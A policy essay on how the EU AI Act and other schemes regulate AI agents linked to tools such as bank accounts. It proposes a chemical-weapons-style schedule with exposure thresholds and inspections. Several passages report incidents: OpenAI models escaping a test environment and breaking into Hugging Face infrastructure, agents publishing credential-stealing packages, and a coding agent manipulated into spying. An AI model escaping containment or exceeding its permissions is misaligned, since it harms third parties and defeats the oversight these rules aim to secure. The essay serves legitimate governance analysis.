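The Act treats a model as a component and a system as a particular set-up that uses the model. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* calls the distinction somewhat artificial. Legislators first wrote the Act for systems with a specific purpose and added the rules on models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

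The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the developer. If its model poses systemic risk, the developer must assess and reduce that risk, whoever its customers are. The software firm is the *provider* of the assistant, which is an AI system. The Act's definition of an AI system includes varying levels of autonomy and outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments", so it covers most agents. The hotel chain is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.

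The software firm could also become a model provider by retraining the model. Under the Commission's test, a company has made a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute (Orrick, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs*, 2025). Even then, CMS's *General-purpose AI models* says the company's duties cover only the changes. Connecting a browser or a bank account uses no training compute, so a firm can greatly extend what a model can do without taking on a model provider's duties. Only the system track can deal with the tools it adds.

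### Two routes into the high-risk class

Most of the Act's duties for AI systems, as opposed to models, apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product regulated by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose, such as recruitment, is listed in Annex III.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency doesn't qualify unless its failure would be dangerous. For example, a program that writes up a hospital pump's records probably wouldn't count, while one that sets the dose would.

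The failure test is the closest the Act comes to a rule on combinations, because it depends on what would happen in the world if the system failed. But it applies only to some actuators. A bank account, for example, isn't a regulated product in this sense. Under the Omnibus, the Act's high-risk duties also no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028, and these will cover a factory robot that runs on a general-purpose model.

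Human approval doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's account of the Commission's draft guidelines. The hotel chain's system would still be high-risk if a manager approved each rejection. If supervised systems were exempt, companies could avoid the rules through token approval. The drawback is that a program that only ranks applicants can be in the same class as an agent that also sends the rejections. Listed uses that pose no significant risk are exempt, but the provider must document its reasoning and register the system.

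### Purpose is set at sale, and tools come later

The Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. This works well for an AI X-ray reader, which does the same thing in every hospital, but badly for an AI office assistant, which a hotel chain can connect to a bank account months after buying it. The provider's documents don't change when that happens, so the assistant's intended purpose under the Act stays the same even though it now has access to a bank account.

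A system's purpose and its tools can change independently. In the table below, the software firm has clearly ruled out recruitment as a use, so the assistant starts outside the high-risk class. The combination rule covers accounts that can pay out more than $10,000 a day without a person's approval.

| Change to the assistant | High-risk class under the AI Act | Combination rule |
|---|---|---|
| The personnel department starts ranking applicants with it | Enters the class | No effect |
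| The finance department lets it pay suppliers $50,000 a day unattended | No effect | Starts to apply |
| The bank then requires a person to approve every payment | No effect | Stops applying |
| The developer replaces the underlying model | No effect, unless the system is already high-risk | No effect |

The first row is less clear-cut in practice. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company whose personnel staff rank candidates by hand but use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare skills, and a university whose teachers use one to draft exam questions and model answers but grade the students themselves. It is uncertain whether either use is close enough to a listed purpose to count. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported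 the series in which the paper appeared, and they would benefit from a higher threshold. Still, a full compliance programme would be hard to justify for a hotel manager who asks for a summary of three CVs.

Agents add a further difficulty because they can take up a high-risk activity that nobody chose for them. Suppose a manager tells the assistant to fill two kitchen vacancies. It finds a folder of applications, ranks them and emails the unsuccessful candidates. A system built to do this would clearly be high-risk, but no one decided to use the assistant for screening. Schnurr concludes that the Act's rule on changes of purpose is poorly suited to systems whose effective purpose comes from their own behaviour.

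There is also usually no record to compare the changed system with, because a general-purpose assistant outside the high-risk class lacks the one that a conformity assessment creates. This assessment checks high-risk systems against the Act's requirements and records what they are for.

### Why a disclaimer is not enough

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19, a provider could not avoid the high-risk class by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service if the rest of its material promotes those uses. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Any limits must be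 clear, concrete and consistent across the contracts, advertising and technical documents.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as, in effect, presuming that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers advertise their general-purpose products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. If the software firm's website shows the assistant sorting CVs, a disclaimer won't keep it out of the high-risk category.

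The guidelines add part of the capability test to a law based on intention, because what a system can foreseeably do now affects what its provider is taken to intend. This makes the high-risk rules harder to avoid, but a vague brochure could also put a cautious firm's chat assistant in the high-risk class, even if no customer ever uses it to judge anyone. The change only helps with uses that the Act lists. For example, the assistant isn't high-risk just because customers will foreseeably let it make payments.

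The guidelines do not appear to be final. The consultation ran until July 23, and in September the European Commission still listed them as a draft on its web page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Who becomes the provider

If the software firm has properly excluded recruitment and the hotel chain uses the assistant for it anyway, the hotel chain replaces the software firm as the system's provider and has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, including the conformity assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July, this applies to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

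A hotel chain would struggle to assess software it didn't build, so the amended Article 25(2) requires the original provider to help. The provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The Omnibus also introduced fines for breaching these duties.

The main limit is that the original provider owes no such help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become high-risk. The draft guidelines already give the software firm a reason to say so in all its materials, and this opt-out gives it another. The hotel chain could then have all of a provider's duties but no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs to fulfil them. This may be fair to a supplier whose customer ignored a clear warning, but it doesn't make the recruiting system any safer. In practice, a careful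 customer will probably stop using the assistant for recruitment, and a careless one will probably carry on without an assessment.

Article 25(4) may offer another way to get the information. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model, tools or other components, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs. It has no opt-out for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk uses, though they may refuse to deal with the hotel chain. It exempts free and open-source tools that are available to the public, which probably include many of the connectors that agents use. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models.

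Article 25(2) also applies only if someone changed the system's purpose. In the kitchen vacancies example, that could be the manager who gave a vague instruction, the software firm that added the tools, or the developer whose model made the plan. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle some of these cases.

### Start dates and older systems

None of these duties apply to high-risk systems yet. The Omnibus postponed them, including those in Article 25, to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for regulated products. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The rules on general-purpose models already apply, so for about another year the developer has duties under the Act while the hotel chain's recruiting tool does not have to meet the high-risk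 requirements.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

Systems on the market by the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, so a firm could put a recruiting agent on the market in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years. It is unclear whether a customer who adds a new tool has changed the agent's design. If adding a tool doesn't count as a design change, the exemption could protect agents that do far more than they did when they first went on sale.

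### What the Code of Practice asks about tools

Developers of models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and others have signed. Following it helps them show that they comply with the Act but doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that an official standard would.

The Code's chapter on safety and security requires developers to test more than the bare model. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, evaluations must bring out what the model can do in practice, including as part of a larger system with tools or scaffolding. For example, a developer might give the model a browser and a program that runs code, set it a goal and watch what it does over many steps. A test of single questions and answers could miss abilities that appear only in such a set-up.

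Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code lists adaptive learning and collusion with other AI systems among the things to consider. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for gaps in the tests and future improvements. If it isn't, they must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again. The safeguards can include access controls, a staged release and protections built into agents.

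This rule on models does try to account for combinations. But the developer tests only with the tools it thinks of, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that it can't fully anticipate the risks of a particular agent design, set of tools and working environment. The Code also addresses only very large-scale risks, leaving smaller problems, such as a rejected cook or an order for 1,000 chairs, to others.

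### Does the Act regulate the wrong thing?

Gardhouse and colleagues call rules like the Act's "artifact-centric", because they cover discrete models and systems while much of the danger from agents comes from deployment, tools and permissions. They illustrate the problem with the Act's requirement that high-risk systems be accurate, consistent and robust. Accuracy is much harder to define for an agent that allocates scarce housing aid than for a program that recognises images, where someone can label the right answers in advance. Efficiency, fairness and local priorities conflict in housing decisions and no single answer is correct, so a certificate of accuracy would be of little help to a housing office deciding whether to let the agent act alone.

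A defender of the Act could reply that a *system* is already a combination. The software firm has to assess a high-risk assistant together with its browser and email, and the safety-component rule can apply to software because of the physical harm its failure would cause. The robustness requirement also covers errors that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems. It would apply to a vending-machine agent that customers persuade to give away its stock, if such an agent were high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves describe agents as composite systems to which several layers of the Act may apply at once. They accept that some problems, such as a model revealing sensitive training data, are best fixed in the model.

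The Act can also apply to tools added later, provided the system is already high-risk. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks outside applicants for shop jobs. Its staff then also use it for internal promotions, feed it attendance records and add a feature that analyses video recordings. If these changes weren't foreseen in the original assessment, they are likely to be a "substantial modification", which makes the retailer the provider and requires a new assessment. This test is close to what a combination rule needs, because it depends on whether an addition changes the risk. Its weakness is that the original provider sets the scope of the first assessment, and a broad enough scope may cover most later additions.

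AI systems that were assessed separately can become riskier when used together. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery. Its score influences a second program that advises on anaesthetic doses and a third that sets the alarm thresholds on the ward. The first program's maker releases an update, within a plan it declared in advance, that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The other two programs were validated on the old scores, so the ward alarm may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. None of the three programs has had a substantial modification, and no single provider is clearly responsible for the chain.

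Monitoring after sale could detect such a fault. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them in use under a written plan, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by September 2, 2027. Providers must also report serious incidents, but the Act defines these narrowly, as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI says that "property" seems to mean physical objects. On that reading, an agent that emptied a customer's bank account might not have caused a serious incident.

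The Act's definition of a serious incident also applies to models, although legislators wrote it for systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack involved about 700 agents but caused no physical damage, so the Act, read literally, would not have required OpenAI to report it. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition, and OpenAI did report the attack. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

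The defence of the Act is therefore fairly strong for systems already classed as high-risk, whose providers must assess the whole set-up, monitor it in use and reassess it when it changes. The criticism is stronger on which systems are classed as high-risk. Giving the hotel chain's assistant control of a large bank account doesn't bring it any closer to that class, and the monitoring duties that might reveal a problem don't apply until it is classed as high-risk. The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas, and payments to suppliers don't obviously belong in any of them. Legislators could instead extend the failure test from regulated products to accounts that software can operate without approval, but they would have to decide how large a loss counts as dangerous.

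## A worked schedule of AI combinations

The schedule below is an illustration. No government or organisation has proposed it, and its dollar figures are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. It covers combinations in which a trained model can start an action, or set its terms, without needing a person's approval first. It also lists actuators by class, with thresholds and duties for each class.

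### Why the entries have to be classes

Suppose legislators listed combinations one at a time, starting with a single bank account as the actuator. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, describes four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes. With 50 models, 200 tools and those four levels, the schedule would need 50 × 200 × 4 = 40,000 entries for that account. A second kind of actuator would need another 40,000.

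Two hundred tools is also far too few. Stein counted 177,436 public tools, and the same account would need about 35 million entries to cover them. The number of public tools had grown 36-fold in roughly a year, so the list would be out of date before anyone could complete it.

Drafting the Chemical Weapons Convention posed a smaller version of this problem, because many of the molecules to be listed differ only in their alkyl groups (side chains of carbon and hydrogen). Under the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, an entry that names several alkyl groups in parentheses covers "all possible combinations" of them, except those the annex expressly exempts. An entry that names four groups for two interchangeable places on a molecule therefore covers ten chemicals.

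An AI schedule can do the same by listing classes of action. A single entry for "sending money from an account" replaces the 40,000 entries, because it covers every model and every tool and reduces the four levels of involvement to whether a person has to approve the payment.

A class can still be too narrow. When states added the Novichok nerve agents to the treaty's schedules, two of the new entries covered large families, but a third named a single compound. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, warned that this left a loophole for close relatives of that compound and recommended listing its whole family. An entry for "card payments" would have the same fault, because an owner could switch the AI agent to bank transfers.

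### Four criteria for listing

A schedule of combinations could use four criteria:

- **Severity:** how much harm one malfunction could do, and to how many people
- **Reversibility:** whether anyone could undo the action afterwards
- **Speed:** how much could happen before a person could step in
- **Ordinary use:** how many people have the same set-up for lawful reasons

Severity and ordinary use come almost directly from the treaty. The other two criteria, speed and reversibility, matter more for software than for chemicals. A chemical plant needs time to make a tonne of anything, whereas an agent can empty an account in minutes, and the owner may or may not get the money back. Stix and colleagues similarly plot loss-of-control scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm.

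Ordinary use is a reason to loosen the controls that the other three factors would justify. A fault in the pump that doses a town's drinking water could poison thousands of people, but every town needs such a pump. The treaty puts phosgene on its least restrictive schedule for a similar reason. The pump belongs in a middle tier, with duties that a waterworks can reasonably meet.

The criteria leave out likelihood, although most risk assessments include it. According to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which collected expert opinion, there are no reliable methods for estimating the risks of advanced AI, so it is hard to tell when a system has crossed a risk threshold. An official can find out how much an account can pay much more easily than how likely a model is to misuse the account.

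### Measuring exposure

Chemicals have weight, and a schedule of combinations needs some equivalent. For actuators that move money, a workable one is *exposure*, the most that could go wrong before somebody intervenes:

exposure = actions per minute × value per action × minutes until someone can stop it

Suppose an agent can send 20 payments a minute at $500 each, and its owner would need 30 minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent. The exposure is 20 × $500 × 30 = $300,000. If the bank enforces a hard cap of $5,000 a day, the agent reaches the cap after ten payments, which take 30 seconds, and the exposure is $5,000. Supervision alone would limit the exposure to $5,000 only if the owner stopped the agent within 30 seconds of every fault.

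The value per action should be the largest the account permits, not the usual one. If the agent normally makes $500 payments but the account permits payments of up to $50,000, the exposure is $30 million.

The number of minutes is the weakest part of the formula, because it depends on people. The count has to start at the first wrong action, since a fault can run for a long time before anyone notices. Knight Capital's staff were at work when its order router failed, and the faulty trading still went on for about 45 minutes. Owners will tend to understate the time. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* warns that AI companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below thresholds. A regulator could assume 24 hours unless the owner has shown a shorter time in an unannounced drill. The uncapped agent's exposure would then be $14.4 million, which gives its owner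 a strong reason to ask the bank for a cap.

A daily cap resets, so losses can accumulate over many days. An agent that wastes $5,000 a day for a month before anyone reads the statements has wasted $150,000. The exposure of a capped account is therefore the cap multiplied by the number of days that could pass before someone notices, or the result of the main formula if that is lower.

### Three tiers and a catch-all

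| Tier | Example combinations | Threshold | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | A weapon that can attack on a model's output; a laboratory that can make Schedule 1 chemicals; controls that could black out a city | None; any working link counts | Permission before connection, approved sites only, regular inspection |
| Registration | Accounts that pay or trade; pumps that dose public water; laboratories that can make a wide range of chemicals; logins that can change software other organisations depend on | Exposure above $100,000, or any set-up whose failure could injure someone | Registration before use, a tested way to stop the system, records of its actions; inspection of physical plant, and of accounts above $1 million |
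| Declaration | Smaller accounts that pay or trade, including those that pay hired workers | Exposure above $10,000 | A yearly return |

The license tier covers combinations that could do severe, permanent harm and that few people have an ordinary reason to build. The other two tiers contain many of the same actuators at different scales. The threshold for inspection is ten times the threshold for registering an account, a ratio copied from the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for Schedule 2 chemicals.

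The yearly return could include a forecast for the coming year as well as a record of the past one. British chemical sites must declare in advance if they expect to produce more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the coming year, according to the UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025). An owner can make a similar forecast for an agent fairly easily, because the account's limits are already in its settings.

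The uncapped payment agent, at $300,000, would have to register. With the $5,000 cap and an owner who checks the account every day, it would have no regulatory obligations. The owner can avoid regulation by making the agent safer, without changing the model or giving up automatic payments.

Some dangerous combinations will be missing from any list, so the schedule needs a purpose test behind it. One possible wording is:

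*Nobody may connect a model to any actuator, listed or not, in order to cause unlawful injury, damage or loss. The access that an owner gives a model must be consistent with the purpose the owner states.*

The second sentence borrows the treaty's condition about types and quantities. If a company describes its agent as a greenhouse assistant but has linked it to a reservoir's sluice gates, an inspector doesn't need to prove what the company was planning. Like the treaty's purpose test, this test does little about accidents, because an owner who honestly misjudges an unlisted actuator violates neither sentence.

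### Why weapons need another measure

The exposure formula fails for anything lethal because it would need a price for a human life. If the price were several million dollars, a single shot would exceed every threshold in the table, and multiplying by shots per minute would make no difference. If the formula counted only damaged property, killing a farmer in an empty field would count as zero. The time until someone can stop the weapon also matters much less when its first action can't be undone.

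The license tier therefore has no threshold. Instead, a license could limit how many attacks a weapon can make, over what area and for how many hours, before a person has to renew its permission. The UN's draft text on autonomous weapons has similar limits. A drone with four munitions and a two-hour limit could make at most four attacks, and an inspector can check this by counting the munitions.

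A combination that includes a weapon should stay on the schedule if the weapon can fire without approval, even if there is a real approval step. For a bank account, a real approval step is enough to take the combination off the schedule.

### Five systems on the schedule

| System | Set-up | Result | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | A card limited to $500 a day; the owner checks it weekly | Exposure of $3,500, so no duties | Good |
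| Trading agent | 100 orders a minute at up to $20,000; 10 minutes to stop | Exposure of $20 million, so registration and inspection | Right tier, inflated figure |
| Armed drone | Searches an area and can attack without approval | License | Good, if the law binds its owner |
| Self-driving laboratory | 10 experiments an hour with $50 of materials each; 8 hours unattended | $4,000 by the formula; registration because of what it can make | Bad by the formula, fair by the product |
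| Coding agent | Runs code on a laptop with open internet access and no logins | No duties | Poor |

**The shopping agent** is an easy case if its spending limit is low. The agent that bought 1,000 office chairs had a $200,000 limit, so it would have been in the registration tier before it placed the order. Registration would not have corrected the mistake, but filling in the form would have shown the company that its agent could misread a request and spend up to $200,000 as a result.

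**The trading agent's** figure is too high because shares keep most of their value after a mistaken purchase. Knight Capital lost roughly 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. A regulator could count only a fraction of each order, and a larger fraction for shares that are hard to sell. It should also accept a broker's existing checks as compliance so that firms don't do the same work twice.

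The schedule does worse with small traders whose agents all sell at once. If 50,000 customers each give an agent $5,000, the agents could put $250 million of shares on sale, yet no customer has to declare anything. Adding up each owner's accounts doesn't help because every account has a different owner.

**The armed drone** belongs in the license tier whichever model it runs. But armies own most armed drones, and a domestic statute would probably exempt military drones, so the entry would have to be part of a treaty to cover them. A lesser problem is that the entry requires the same license for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles as for a drone that hunts for people, so it would need an exemption like the Pentagon's for such defences.

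**The self-driving laboratory**, in which a model designs experiments and robots carry them out, comes to $4,000 under the formula, below the shops and offices in the declaration tier. That figure is a poor guide to its danger. A laboratory that can only blend paint pigments needs no entry, while one with a general stock of chemicals and equipment for making new molecules should register. The treaty makes a similar distinction for versatile chemical plants, but its thresholds there are in hundreds of tonnes. A robot that makes a few grams at a time would never reach them, and a few grams of nerve agent can kill. The entry therefore has to be based on what the equipment and materials can produce, which takes a chemist to judge.

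**The coding agent** is the combination the schedule handles worst. It has no account to pay from and no login that can change anyone else's software, so it is not on the schedule. Yet an agent much like it can do a lot of damage. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) recount in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* that a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Anthropic's coding agent into spying on roughly 30 targets around the world. The agent carried out 80–90% of the attack by itself. No one can put a value on the action "run some code", because it covers harmless code that sorts a spreadsheet as well as code that breaks into a ministry's computers.

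Listing "code execution with internet access" as a class would cover this case, but it would also require a large share of the world's programmers to register. The schedule instead lists logins that can change software other organisations depend on. That covers an agent given a login to a hospital's live database, but not one that starts without logins and steals them. The purpose test makes the spying unlawful, but a prohibition does not by itself prevent it. The company that hosts the model is better placed to act against attacks like this one, since it can see the requests as they arrive.

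### How published schemes sort agents

Several organisations have published ways of grading agents, mostly as voluntary guidance.

Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability framework, from Khoo and colleagues, includes two worked examples. An organisation rates each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood, then sets its own "relevance threshold" for both. The first example is a research agent with 38 applicable risks. With thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 of these are relevant, and the team has to adopt or adapt 17 controls. The second, an agent that builds web apps for people who can't program, has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 are relevant. It has more relevant risks partly because the agent has greater powers and partly because its owner chose a lower threshold for likelihood.

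That flexibility is useful inside an organisation, which understands its own operations. It would not work in a statute, because the party with the duties would also decide when those duties begin.

The IMDA framework considers the scope of an agent's actions, whether people can reverse them, and how autonomous the agent is. These criteria are close to the ones above. At one of the framework's levels of human involvement, a person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a predefined amount. IMDA lets the organisation choose that amount, whereas a schedule would in effect set it in law.

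Liu and colleagues' framework shares the acronym ARC with the Singaporean one but is a separate project. It scores an agent from one to three on twelve dimensions, including reversibility and "blast radius", the scale of potential harm. A three on any dimension puts the agent in the highest tier, because harmless features, however many, should not cancel out a dangerous one. An agent is also placed in that tier if it operates at the highest of the framework's five autonomy levels, where the user can only watch.

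The license tier works the opposite way from the exposure formula, in which a tight cap offsets high speed. Each approach seems right for a different kind of actuator. A bank's cap limits the loss however fast the agent is, so an owner should get credit for it. Nothing comparable makes up for a weapon that picks the wrong target, so the license tier depends only on whether the link works.

Liu and colleagues' scoring also shows how easily a detailed rubric can go wrong. Of the seven typical kinds of agent they rate, four are high-risk, three are medium-risk and none is low-risk, partly because remembering a single session is enough to rule out a low rating. Their typical payment agent is only medium-risk, while a system that only gives advice is high-risk because it may handle regulated data. The payment agent gets a one for "action authority", a score the rubric reserves for read-only or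 advisory systems. Full authority to execute transactions should score a three, which alone would have moved the agent to the high-risk tier. They acknowledge that scores are subjective and that different users may reach different results, so a firm with money at stake would presumably choose the lower score.

CASX, the proposal behind *What Should Governments Do?*, combines capability, autonomy, scale and access. *The CASX Framework* (Smith and Leiss, 2026) illustrates it with star ratings. It gives five stars for capability to OpenAI's o3-High, for autonomy to Claude 4.5 with its developer kit, and for scale to DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. These ratings were already at the maximum in early 2026, so they leave no room for the stronger models released since. The framework gives no example for access, the dimension that matters most for a combination, and does not publish the thresholds at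 which duties would begin. It also suggests a limit on the probability of losing control, modelled on the Canadian nuclear regulator's limit for severe damage to a reactor core, but leaves the figure as "X". Engineers can work out a reactor's figure from decades of data on pumps and valves, but nothing similar exists for AI. Leiss and Smith's book *Treacherous Tech* is due in spring 2027 and may supply the missing numbers.

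China's scheme is the closest to a schedule with legal force. In May 2026, three Chinese agencies issued joint opinions on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates in full. The opinions divide decisions into those reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorization, and those an agent may make alone. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses to permit and can require filing, testing and product recalls. Entertainment and office work get lighter treatment, such as self-assessment and oversight by platforms.

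Sorting by sector is simple, but it has the same weakness as the EU's list of uses. An agent that pays suppliers $50,000 a day could end up in the lighter group because it does office work, even though it can lose more money than many agents in banks. The opinions set no thresholds, so much depends on what the sector regulators do next.

### Who amends the list, and how fast

The first change to the treaty's schedules took about 20 months from proposal to entry into force. In the 13 months to February 2026, the number of public tool packages that can make payments grew more than thirtyfold. Class entries cover most of this growth, since a new payment tool falls under the existing entry for payment tools. The list would need amending mainly when agents get access to a new kind of actuator.

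Under one workable arrangement, a regulator could add an entry to the schedule within 30 days if it published its reasons under the four criteria. The entry would lapse after a year unless the legislature confirmed it, and only the legislature could change the criteria. Requiring reasons matters because powers to act quickly are easy to misuse. Anthropic says the US restrictions on its models came with no such explanation.

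Written criteria also help people to agree. As Costanzi and Koblentz describe, Russia's rival proposal for the treaty's schedules had five parts. The OPCW's staff found that the chemicals in the fifth part did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, Russia eventually dropped that part, and states adopted the rest by consensus. Without the criteria, refusing the fifth part would have looked like a purely political decision. Most disputes about AI are likely to be less bitter than this one, which was between Russia and countries accusing it of a poisoning.

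The regulator would need advice from a panel of specialists, but many of the people who know most about agents work for companies that sell them. The expert survey identifies conflicts of interest as a problem in setting thresholds and in checking whether a system has crossed them. The panel could take evidence from those companies without giving them a vote.

Western governments knew about the Novichok nerve agents by the 1990s but did not try to list them under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Costanzi and Koblentz, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new kind of poison. A regulator that discovers AI agents can open a certain make of industrial valve would face a similar problem, since listing the make would show attackers what to target. It could list "valves in chemical plants" as a class instead, which would reveal much less.

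As another precaution, new entries in the AI schedule should cover any combination that was working at some point in the previous year, at least for record-keeping. States don't have to declare a chemical facility that they dismantled before the new chemical entries took effect. In April 2018, a month after the Salisbury poisoning, Russia announced that it would demolish the institute where, according to former Soviet scientists, chemists first developed the Novichoks. An owner can disconnect an AI agent much faster than a state can demolish an institute, and can reconnect it a week later.

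### Systems built to stay just below a threshold

If duties begin at $10,000, some owners will set their caps at $9,900. This is a serious problem for a threshold based on computing power, because a model trained with slightly less computation is about as capable as one just over the line. It is less worrying for a threshold based on exposure, because an owner who lowers a cap from $12,000 to $9,900 reduces what the agent can lose by 17.5%, which is roughly what the law is meant to achieve.

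Some ways of lowering the declared exposure are harmful because they leave the danger unchanged. The obvious one is to split one budget among twelve accounts, and adding up everything that one owner controls would catch most of these cases. An owner could also claim that it can stop an agent in five minutes when it really takes an hour, which cuts the declared exposure to a twelfth. The 24-hour assumption makes that harder, but a drill that staff expected would still produce an unrealistically short time. A third method is to design the approval step so that people click through it without checking. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond, and a regulator could disregard approvals from a manager who approves everything within two seconds.

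Light duties at the lowest threshold also help, because hardly anyone will redesign a payment system to avoid one form a year. The $100,000 threshold, where registration begins, gives people more reason to do so. Legislators could phase in the registration duties between $100,000 and $1 million, though this would make the table more complicated. They would also have to raise the figures with inflation, or the schedule would slowly extend to purchases that are smaller in real terms.

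## Checking compliance: declarations, inspections and logs

An owner who caps a payment agent at $9,900 a day stays below a $10,000 threshold only if the cap works, so someone must be able to check that it does. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states have checked each other's chemical industries since 1997 through yearly declarations, site visits and a special procedure for suspected violations. Software is harder to check than chemicals, so inspectors of AI combinations should expect their work to be at least as difficult.

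### From a company to The Hague

A British plant that makes ordinary organic chemicals enters its yearly figures in an online database. The national authority, a government office that deals with about 350 organisations a year, then sends the declarations to the OPCW, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Governments have 90 days after the end of each year to declare that year's activities.

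Of the 90 states that declared relevant activities for 2024, 21 missed the deadline, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Belgium's declaration was a day late, and Kuwait's arrived almost a year late, on March 30, 2026. For 2025, 66 states with something to declare met the deadline.

The declarations are also hard to use. Nearly a third of the states that submit them use non-standard formats, some of them handwritten, and staff have to type in the data, according to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its scientific advisers. Declarations can range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. The OPCW therefore lacks the structured data it needs to spot anomalies easily, such as exports that don't match the importing country's declaration. The working group recommends using an AI system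 to digitise the declarations and having experts check the results.

A register of AI combinations could require a single digital format from the start. The regulator could then compare each owner's declaration with the bank's own list of accounts that software can operate. If an account appeared only on the bank's list, the regulator would know which owner to ask about it. Existing financial, water and laboratory regulators could act as the national authority for the firms they already oversee, though someone would have to combine their lists to find owners with several kinds of actuator.

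### What inspectors do at a plant

The OPCW selects sites using algorithms based on apparent risk and the time since the last visit, according to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, which also gives the notice periods and time limits below. The inspection figures come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Type of site | Minimum notice | Longest inspection | Inspections in 2025 |
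|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours | No limit | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 120 hours | 24 hours | 130 |

A team usually has two to four inspectors. They hear a company briefing, tour the plant with government escorts, and compare the declaration with production records, invoices and stock counts. For scheduled chemicals, they also calculate a mass balance to check that what the site had at the start, plus what it made and bought, equals what it used, sold, lost and still has. If a site started with 10 tonnes, made 50 and can account for only 55, the inspectors will ask about the other 5 tonnes.

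Companies can protect trade secrets by covering equipment, logging off unrelated computers or letting inspectors pick a few documents from a larger set. The guide advises using these methods sparingly, because routine use looks suspicious.

The team drafts its findings within 24 hours, and the final report usually follows within two weeks. Small errors, such as an outdated company name, are common. The most serious finding is an "uncertainty", which inspectors can report if missing records prevent a mass balance or if the site doesn't give them enough access. In Britain, failing to keep adequate records is an offence in itself. An AI law would need a similar offence, or an owner could escape a bad finding by deleting the logs.

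### Decades between visits

Plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals are the largest category. In Britain, 66 organisations declared such production in 2025, and inspectors carried out 3 inspections of them. At that rate, an average site would wait 22 years between inspections (66 ÷ 3). At the rate of the past ten years, which include the pandemic, it would wait about 19 years. Some of these sites are too small to be inspected, so the wait for the rest is somewhat shorter.

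The wait for an inspection is probably longer worldwide. Past OPCW annual reports recorded more than 4,000 of these plants, and at 130 inspections a year, inspectors would need about 30 years to cover 4,000.

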